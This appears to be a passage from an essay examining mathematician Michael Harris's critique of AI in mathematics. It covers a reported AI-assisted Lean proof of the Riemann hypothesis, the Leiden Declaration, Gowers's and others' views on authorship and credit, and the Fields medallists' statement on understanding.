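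Whoever is right about the prompt, the affair gives some support to Harris's worry about secrecy. Mathematicians who believe that a company can finish their work within days of hearing a rumour have a reason to stop talking about unfinished work. But Alpöge also works for an AI company, so the quarrel is not simply between academics and industry.

### The Riemann hypothesis

Bernhard Riemann studied the function

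ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2^s + 1/3^s + 1/4^s + …

which mathematicians extend to complex numbers s for which the sum itself makes no sense. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. His hypothesis of 1859 is that every other zero has real part ½, which puts them all on a single "critical line". If so, the primes are in a certain sense as random as possible.

Anthropic's system Claude tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis in the summer of 2026 and failed, but Anthropic reported that the attempt raised the proven minimum share of zeros on the line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) wrote in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that by 19 November AI had also shown that no zero is more than 3/8 away from the line. At dinner that evening, someone asked him whether a full proof was still several years off, and he advised against being sure of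 such things.

The next morning Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof." The proof also covers the generalised Riemann hypothesis, which makes the same claim about a family of related functions. On the same day he and Buckmaster released a stronger Navier–Stokes result, a blowup with no outside force.

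Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean instead of an ordinary paper. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks this is probably more Lean than people have ever written. A day after the release, independent mathematicians reported that several proof-checkers had accepted every step.

In June, Harris had written in the Boston Review that when mathematicians talk about becoming obsolete, the "point of no return" is often an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He said many of them imagined it as a nightmare in which "a million-line proof" marks the defeat of human understanding; the real proof is 17 million lines long.

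### Can anybody understand the proof?

So far nobody can. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge tried to produce a readable version, but it ran past 250,000 pages and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". Reading it at twenty pages a day would take 34 years.

People can still check what Lean has proved, because the statement is short:

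∀s [ ζ(s) = 0 and s is not −2, −4, −6, … → Re(s) = ½ ]

A mathematician can read that line, and the definition of ζ behind it, without reading any of the proof. This addresses most of Harris's worry about whether a formal version means the same as the readable one, but only for the theorem's statement, because the proof has no readable version to compare.

The proof is as good as any could be by the Central Dogma, but it has achieved almost nothing yet by Harris's account, in which a proof should give mathematicians a reason and a feel for what to try next. Proofs usually meet both standards. This proof also fits poorly with Massot's expectation that Lean proofs would one day be easier to read than traditional ones.

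This may change, since the Riemann proof was only two weeks old in early December. After Claude's partial result in the summer, two mathematicians at Anthropic studied its paper and wrote a concise note explaining the proof to experts. The original argument was no doubt far shorter than the Riemann proof, but their note shows that people can sometimes turn a machine's proof into one they understand.

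A proof that nobody understands is also more useful than Harris's essay suggests. Mathematicians wanted a theorem they could build on, as well as the reason he says they were looking for. In 1976 Gary Miller published a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on the generalised Riemann hypothesis. If the hypothesis holds, then for every odd number n that is not prime, testing n with the numbers up to 2(ln n)² will show that it is not prime. For a hundred-digit n, this means trying numbers up to about 106,000. No amount of numerical evidence could make that guarantee a theorem, but a proof does, even if nobody has read it. Mathematicians have had other tests with unconditional guarantees since 2002, so a proof changes little in practice for primality testing, but many other results in number theory also assume the hypothesis.

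### Where does the ability come from?

Some of Harris's claims are about how AI systems work, and evidence could refute them. In *Mathematics is not rational, really!* he took up a question Timothy Chow had asked on a mailing list about the foundations of mathematics. Chow was astonished that language models can do mathematics at all, because he thought that training on vast amounts of text does not reward them for logically correct statements. He wondered whether ordinary language contains enough logic for a system to learn it from statistics.

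Harris liked the idea but offered a different explanation. He had repeatedly heard that mathematicians are deeply involved in training the systems, and that industrial secrecy hides how much they do. If so, some of the systems' apparent intelligence comes from hidden experts, much as he had suggested about Aletheia.

In a private message that Harris published in *Mathematics is not rational, really!*, Tony Feng, a mathematician with long experience of the leading models, wrote that people overestimate how much of the models' mathematical ability comes from deliberate training. He said that most academics who work with the companies only give feedback on the models or join side projects for fun, and that he had not passed on any of his own expertise when he trained models himself. He thought that, to a first approximation, mathematical intelligence "arises naturally out of statistical pattern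 matching at huge scale."

Someone else on the mailing list asked Claude, which gave a third explanation, reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. In a simple version, a model writes eight solutions to a problem and two reach the right answer. Each right solution scores 1 and each wrong one 0, so the average is 0.25. Training then makes each right solution more likely, in proportion to how far it scored above the average (0.75), and each wrong one less likely, in proportion to how far it scored below (0.25). Over many problems, the model becomes more likely to use ways of reasoning that tend to succeed.

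If this is right, Chow was mistaken that training gives no feedback about truth, and Feng's remark about pattern matching leaves out an important step. It would also weaken Harris's explanation, because somebody has to supply problems with known answers, but no expert has to show the machine how to solve them. Harris replied that the paper Claude cited, a January 2025 paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, was "ancient history" and so didn't settle anything.

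Feng's testimony is better evidence than Harris's, because Feng has trained models and Harris was repeating what others had told him. But Feng is one person describing his own work, and companies do recruit experts, as the Handshake email shows. Nobody outside the companies can say how much difference those experts make. Harris joked that only a philosopher-king with the power of subpoena could find out. He didn't withdraw his suggestion, but he printed the reply that undermined it and considered what would follow if Feng were right. Gottlob Frege developed symbolic logic partly to oppose the philosopher John Stuart Mill's view that the rules of logic come from experience. Harris enjoyed the irony that machines descended from Frege's logic might now seem to prove Mill right.

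### Why do companies want theorems?

Readers of Silicon Reckoner also argued with Harris in August about the companies' motives. A commenter whom Harris addressed as Tony, apparently Feng again, said the idea that the companies want to "solve math" as a marketing gimmick was a misconception and did not match his experience of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. He admitted that people at Google, himself included, had at first been overexcited by their results, but said they had since shown considerable restraint.

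Harris answered that the private experience of mathematicians inside the companies was not particularly relevant, and that one should look at what executives tell investors, giving Brockman's interview as his example. The commenter saw nothing wrong with the interview. He said that OpenAI was trying to build general abilities and had a right to announce important problems it solved along the way. He was confident that it had solved many more than ten and kept quiet about the rest.

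Another reader gave three reasons for the companies' interest: publicity, staff mathematicians who enjoy the work, and the discovery that methods developed for mathematics competitions also helped with writing software. This reader thought the last reason mattered most, but called the account a mixture of speculation and gossip. Yet another pointed out that finding a counterexample resembles finding a security hole in a program.

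These explanations are compatible. Brockman's interview shows that OpenAI uses theorems to impress investors, but not that it sought them for that purpose. Harris's broader point, that companies choose problems for their own reasons, holds under every explanation the readers gave except that staff like mathematics.

### How have his predictions done?

Harris made few predictions. In early 2022 he told critics that formalization concerned few mathematicians. He could still say so based on the number of people involved, since in June 2026 he gave the membership of the Lean community as 437. But machines made formalization important without most mathematicians taking it up. The autumn's two most famous results both came with Lean proofs, and one of them has no other proof.

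His warning that every month would bring new announcements has come true, and if anything it was too modest. In the same essay he wrote of the companies' "math fantasies", the main one being a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. He never said that it would not happen, but readers could easily have taken "fantasies" to mean that it was a long way off. They would have done better to trust the argument from Go, even though he was right to criticise its logic. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' "Move 37", after a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against Lee Sedol. Yates thinks people will remember the proof as the moment they realised that AI had overtaken them.

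Harris also warned that machine-written papers could overwhelm peer review, but several readers thought AI might rescue it. The commenter called Tony said that almost every paper of appreciable length contains serious mistakes and that models now help him catch his own. Another reader described a preprint that went from journal to journal for four years before several models found the same serious but fixable error. That reader wanted an objective measurement of how well models referee, "rather than relying on anecdotes".

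Harris replied that he had published more than his fair share of mistakes "without causing mathematics to capsize", and that AI refereeing would make mathematics depend on AI companies. Tony answered that universities could run models with freely downloadable weights on a few graphics processors. Harris asked who would keep training them. Free models reduce the dependence, since no company can take back a file a university already has, but someone would still have to train newer versions.

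### Values

No theorem can show that mathematics should aim at something other than human understanding. AI's results can only show what would be lost by keeping human understanding as the aim. One reader pressed this point by comparing some proposals for protecting mathematicians to wishing that Grigori Perelman had never proved the Poincaré conjecture, so that a large community could have worked on it for decades more. Harris called it "brutally reductive" to say that the community exists to solve problems, and asked for what or whom it would be solving them.

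Harris's question has more force since November. The work is over if the point was to know whether the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it has hardly begun if the point was to know why. Romero took the first view when he wrote, a day after the announcement, that "mathematicians witness a field die". Harris had complained in June that industry publicity, repeated uncritically by the media, gives a distorted picture of what mathematics is for, and Romero's remark is a fair example.

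Still, the reader had found a weakness in Harris's position. Someone who wants to understand the primes should be glad to learn that the hypothesis is true, even from a machine, because nobody would then have to waste time looking for a counterexample. Harris's values give him reasons to object to how a company gets a result, but little reason to object to the result itself.

He has also proposed that the public should own AI and "share in the profits." A reader of the newsletter replied that this was communism. Someone, presumably Harris, told the reader not to be confused by labels and linked to the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly dividend. The comparison treats mathematics and other human writing as a common resource, like oil, from which companies profit. This is in slight tension with his statement that mathematical understanding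 "can't be monetized", though he could say that the companies are selling something else.

### Has he changed his mind?

Harris has changed how he describes formalization, but not his opinion of it. He wrote in the Boston Review that it had matured into "a self-sustaining branch of mathematics in its own right", much more than he had granted in 2022. Two months later he still called its use in research mathematics almost always a waste of time. By June he also accepted that an AI system had proved an interesting theorem, though he doubted that it had done so unaided.

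Most of the other changes are tactical. In 2022 he ruled out working with Google. In 2025 he wrote his own questions for the machines. By June 2026 he had helped draft the Leiden Declaration with colleagues, some of whom collaborated with industry laboratories, and he acknowledged that its passages on industry were a compromise. That August he was considering forbidding the formalization of his papers. Throughout, he said that mathematics is a human activity and that people should decide its future.

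His latest known comments date from August 2026, before OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof and three months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis.

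## Who shares his view of what mathematics is for, and who rejects it?

Harris has quarrelled with Lean users, but thousands of mathematicians have signed a statement he helped to write. Some prominent colleagues who declined to sign also agree with him that human understanding matters. They disagree with him mainly about whether credit must always go to a person.

### The Leiden Declaration

In September 2025 about sixty mathematicians, computer scientists, philosophers, historians and social scientists met at the Lorentz Center in Leiden. Sixteen of them, including Harris, spent the next eight months writing the *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (Alper, Barany, Chavarri Villarello and colleagues, 2026), which came out on 2 June. Rodrigo Ochigame, an anthropologist in the group, said in Gizmodo's *A New Declaration Warns AI Could Threaten the Foundations of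 Mathematics* that they debated every point until all agreed, which "tested everyone's patience".

The declaration lists five values that its authors consider characteristic of mathematical research:

1. Proofs give the highest degree of certainty and also help people understand why a result is true.
2. Results have specific authors, who take credit for them and answer for their correctness.
3. Anyone can check an argument independently, and in principle nobody needs proprietary knowledge or equipment to understand it.
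4. Mathematicians evaluate work by shared standards of depth, difficulty and significance.
5. Mathematics produces understanding and judgment as well as results, and mathematicians decide for themselves what to work on.

The authors think AI threatens all five. For example, models often return results without citing the work behind them, and companies' involvement may lead mathematicians to choose questions because machines can answer them. The declaration asks mathematicians to disclose the tools they use, professional bodies to support research laboratories independent of industry, and governments to regulate AI companies. It does not ask for a ban.

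The most disputed recommendation is to "affirm the humanity of authorship". Under it, both credit and responsibility for results should stay with people in the mathematical community and not pass to an automated system. According to the recommendation, AI may obscure the collective human labour behind a result but does not replace it.

More than 2,100 people had signed the Leiden Declaration by 11 June, according to Harris, and more than 3,300 by the beginning of August. Its *Signatories* page later showed 4,443.

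### What a signature means

The International Mathematical Union endorsed the declaration. Ulrike Tillmann, then its vice president and now its president-elect, called mathematics "a profoundly human endeavour". In a signing comment quoted by a Hacker News user, Terence Tao "wholeheartedly" endorsed the declaration's statements and recommendations. Peter Scholze came closest to Harris's view. In the press release, which Harris posted on Silicon Reckoner, Scholze says that the goal of research is "human understanding of mathematics" and that mathematics can thrive only in a community of human mathematicians. He works on his own ideas without AI and tries to avoid reading AI-written text.

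But people can endorse the declaration without sharing Harris's views. He describes its authors' relations to AI as "extremely varied", and one of them, Jarod Alper, lists Google DeepMind as a second affiliation. Leiden University's *Leiden is gaining a reputation for hosting meetings on integrity in science* (2026) quotes a *Nature* editorial that found both deep sceptics and optimists among the supporters. The press release also includes praise from Avigad and Buzzard, who both promote the formalization that Harris considers mostly a waste of time.

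The declaration departs from Harris in two places. It asks authors to provide formal proofs "where feasible and appropriate", but two months later Harris was thinking of forbidding the formalization of his own papers. Harris also calls human understanding the primary goal of mathematics, whereas the declaration says that people do research for many reasons, from curiosity to solving practical problems, and values certainty alongside understanding.

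Signatories do not necessarily support every recommendation. Geordie Williamson, a mathematician at the University of Sydney, signed because he thought it critical to affirm human understanding, but commented that allowing only human authors was "already (!) unrealistic".

A reader of Silicon Reckoner who had helped to hire postdoctoral researchers objected that the declaration asks mathematicians to disclose all their use of AI, and suggests that using it may be immoral, but includes nothing to stop hiring committees from holding the disclosures against them. The reader expected the result to be "don't ask, don't tell." This is a real gap, because mathematicians will disclose less if disclosure can hurt their chances of being hired.

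In Silicon Reckoner's *News, rumors, gossip*, Harris reports that several people at a conference in Utah told him they agreed with everything he had written in the newsletter. They are a poor sample of his readers, since admirers are the most likely to introduce themselves.

### Why Gowers did not sign

In *Thoughts about the Leiden Declaration* (26 July 2026), Timothy Gowers explains why he attended the Leiden workshop but did not sign the declaration. Gowers, a Fields medallist who has worked on automatic theorem proving, is glad the declaration exists but thinks it is too confident in several places. He accepts that mathematicians widely hold the five values, and asks which of them are worth fighting for.

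He would keep rigorous proof, which he thinks will matter even more as AI produces more mathematics. He is less sure about credit, and tests it by imagining a future in three steps:

1. AI reads the literature and solves many of the problems it finds there on its own.
2. It formalizes its solutions, so that nobody seriously doubts them.
3. If the proofs are hard to read, AI explains the ideas well, in as much detail as anyone wants.

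He says that by the second step, a person would have nothing to take credit or responsibility for. The third step removes the objection that people would have the results without the ideas. He says the obvious reason for mathematicians to resist such a future is that it would take much of the fun out of the subject, and he would be sad to lose a way of life that has sustained him for forty years. But he doesn't think the pleasure of "a tiny fraction of the world's population" can justify making mathematics far slower. He points out that most stars have no name, and suggests that people might get used to theorems that belong to nobody.

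The proof of the Riemann hypothesis four months later reached the second step but not the third, so the future Gowers described has only partly come about.

He does want to resist the destruction of mathematical culture. He imagines a pandemic that kills every mathematician and nobody else. The literature would survive, but no one would know what to do with it, and reviving the tradition would take decades. AI could have the same effect more slowly if people stopped spending years becoming experts, even as the literature grew enormously.

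Harris shares Gowers's fear for the culture of mathematics, which is close to what Harris means by "knowledge collapse", but they disagree about the remedy. Gowers thinks saving the culture requires mathematicians to care less about who owns a result. If person A gets an AI system to solve an important problem with a single prompt, and person B works through the solution and explains it so that others can learn from it, Gowers would give B most of the credit.

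The principle of human authorship doesn't decide between A and B, since both are human. If every theorem must have a human author, A may seem the natural choice, even if A has not understood the proof. The declaration also suggests that journals and societies might require human descriptions of the central arguments in machine-made proofs. This is a better safeguard because it would protect understanding no matter whose name came first.

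Gowers sees a weakness in his own proposal too. He asks why a future AI could not do B's job, writing the ideal textbook for each reader after a short conversation about their tastes. He has no answer, so rewarding people for explanation may only work for a while.

Mathematicians may also lose credit without anyone deciding to give it up. Bachman points out in *The Leiden Declaration* that mathematicians cite the results they use directly but not the results behind those. If a person proves theorem P, an AI system uses P to prove Q, and another system uses Q to prove R, the paper on R will cite Q but not P. As machine-made proofs multiply, human work will be further back in the chain, even if every citation is correct.

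Gowers also does not fully share the declaration's concern about companies setting the agenda. If a company produced a lot of uninteresting research, he argues, its money would not persuade mathematicians to admire it. Typically, mathematicians say a system can do one thing but not another, and companies then feel challenged to do the other. Mathematicians therefore influence the companies, but that influence can turn mathematics into a series of tests for AI.

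### Harris's reply

Harris answered in *Mathematics is not rational, really!* within about a week. He argued that "author" is a social convention, and a fairly recent one according to the French philosopher Michel Foucault, so mathematicians will have to decide politically who qualifies. He later suggested that people who felt strongly could lobby editorial boards.

His best evidence comes from the historian Peter Galison's work on particle physics, where experiments grew too large for anyone to say who the experimenter was. In 1988 the team behind a detector at Stanford decided that all its physicists would be authors of every physics paper, and that its engineers would also be authors of the first. The team published this policy years before the detector measured anything. In 1994 another team, at Fermilab near Chicago, required authors to spend twelve hours a week on a range of tasks,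 a number nobody could have deduced from the meaning of "author".

Harris then gave his own criterion, that an author must intend to be one. If a pile of blocks fell and happened to spell out a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, he wrote, the blocks would not be its author. On responsibility, he cited the leak of poisonous gas from a Union Carbide tank at Bhopal in India. Courts argued for decades about who was to blame, but nobody proposed convicting the tank.

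A reader of Silicon Reckoner accused Harris of contradicting himself by denying that reasoning could settle the question and then reasoning about it. The reader added that old words often apply to new things without anyone having to decide that they do. Nobody spoke of robots falling before robots existed, but the reader argued that whether a robot can fall is not a political choice. Harris told the reader, "You are confusing rhetoric with reasoning," and said he saw no contradiction between reporting that writers disagree about a word and giving his own opinion.

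His first answer is good. People who expect a vote to decide a question still give reasons for voting one way, and the physicists presumably had reasons for their rules. But some reasons are better than others, so the arguments behind a political decision can still be criticised. Harris gave up a defence unnecessarily when he called his own argument rhetoric.

Harris's criterion has a more serious problem. If AI systems have no intentions, it follows that they are not authors, but not that some person must be. Harris wrote that Gowers thinks AI should be eligible for authorship, but Gowers does not say so in his post. He says that no human deserves credit for the solution of Erdős's unit distance problem, which an OpenAI system found, and he imagines theorems without owners. Harris's falling blocks fit this view, because a proof that they spelled out would have no author. Another reader noticed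 that Foucault's essay ends by imagining a culture in which writing circulates "without any need for an author", which sounds more like Gowers than Harris.

Thomas Hales also declined to endorse the declaration. Harris says that when they spoke in Philadelphia, Hales gave the passage on authorship as one of his reasons and, like Gowers, pointed to the unit distance result.

Harris called authorship "the first really controversial point" in the declaration and said its authors would respond together. In Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship*, he asked critics to leave the group alone while it debated its response. No joint response is known.

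### What the companies do

On the day Harris published his reply, OpenAI announced ten new results and expressed "deep respect and understanding" for people concerned about AI's effect on mathematics, including the declaration's signatories. It then said that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would misrepresent how it was produced. OpenAI's staff had helped prepare the manuscripts and formalize the proofs, and the company accepted responsibility for their correctness, but it credited the mathematical arguments to its system.

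Harris called this a "blatant contradiction" of the declaration that OpenAI professed to respect. A reader replied that people can respect a statement and disagree with it, which is surely right. In a private message that Harris quoted, one of the declaration's other authors made the better complaint that OpenAI's people were taking "all responsibility and no credit". The declaration ties credit to responsibility, so whoever gains from a result also answers for its mistakes.

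OpenAI had explained its practice differently in May. According to Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the paper on the unit distance problem named only "OpenAI" as its author. When the blog mentioned the people who had prompted the system and checked the proof, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at the company, objected on the grounds that the whole company had contributed. This defence resembles the declaration's line about collective human labour. By August, OpenAI was crediting its new arguments to the machine.

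In May a commenter on Computational Complexity noticed that Anthropic had announced another disproof of the same conjecture with "Claude" as an author. Quanta Magazine's *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (November 2026) reported that Anthropic still listed Claude as an author, while OpenAI still signed papers as a company.

Neither practice meets the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society for computer scientists, which Harris cites in his support. It requires each author to be "an identifiable human being" and does not allow collective authorship. *Authorship in the AI Age* says that most publishers also refuse to list AI tools as authors, because the tools cannot take responsibility. Journal rules therefore support Harris for now. But Gowers says that almost all new mathematics reaches its readers as preprints and that journals add only a little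 prestige, so their rules may not matter much.

Harris also used the analogy of a train that took him to Philadelphia. Nobody had suggested that he pay his fare to the train, he wrote, although it "did most of the work". But he did pay the railway, so if credit works like a train fare, the theorem should belong to the company that runs the machine. OpenAI signs its papers that way, but it is surely not what Harris wants.

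Few people at the large AI companies have signed the declaration. As of 31 July, Harris found no signatories who listed Microsoft, Amazon, OpenAI or Anthropic as an affiliation, and DeepMind appeared only as Alper's second affiliation. AxiomMath had several signatories and Harmonic had one. Harris inferred that the industry was hostile. He may be right, but employees may also have been reluctant to sign a public text that criticises their employers.

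### The Fields medallists

On 11 September 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes result, 25 Fields medallists, including Tao, Scholze and Maryna Viazovska, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. Tao (2026) invited others to sign it. Howlett (2026), in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*, describes the statement as a sign of growing alarm among mathematicians.

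The medallists accept that AI can now solve major problems. They object to companies treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving a problem is only a proxy for the real goal, which is understanding. When only people could solve hard problems, a solution usually meant that somebody had understood something new and could teach it to others. A machine can solve problems without anyone understanding more, and then the number of solved problems no longer measures understanding.

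This supports Harris more strongly than the declaration does, because it puts understanding first and comes from people whose careers have depended heavily on solving problems. But it does not commit them to his attitude towards the companies. Martin Hairer, another of the 25, belongs with Gowers and Tillmann to an independent advisory group that has been helping OpenAI coordinate the release of new results.

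### Understanding without ownership

The idea that mathematics is for understanding is much older than this dispute. Collas (2026) quotes the Fields medallist William Thurston, who wrote in 1994, "What we are producing is human understanding."

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, make a similar case but welcome AI. They expect it to uncover a great deal of interesting mathematics, and say people should preserve and expand humanity's ability to develop, understand and communicate mathematics rather than compete to produce theorems. They would give up the "ownership culture" of priority and publication records, and have departments judge candidates more by talks, discussion, oral examinations and mentoring, which show whether a person understands the subject. They agree with Harris about the aim of mathematics and with Gowers about credit, so Harris's view of the aim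 does not depend on human authorship.

András Juhász, an Oxford mathematician, is more critical of the recent statements. In Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026), he says that many of them confuse mathematicians' fears for their jobs, which he shares, with the aim of research. He would preserve people's ability to understand and explore mathematics, but would not leave problems unsolved to protect a familiar way of working. He thinks the goal is to enlarge public knowledge and understanding, whether people or machines make the discoveries.

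Even the reader who told Harris that the mathematical community exists to solve problems wanted to understand something new by solving them, and counted other people's interest as a bonus. Harris replied that some mathematicians may be "genuine solipsists", but that most do not see the profession this way. He added that mathematics has no single "reason for existence", which fits the declaration's many reasons for research better than it fits his own emphasis on one primary goal.

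The reader still wanted a mathematical reason to preserve the community, because a social reason would not persuade people outside it. Gowers's imagined pandemic provides a mathematical reason, because without a community of experts, nobody would know what to do with the results.
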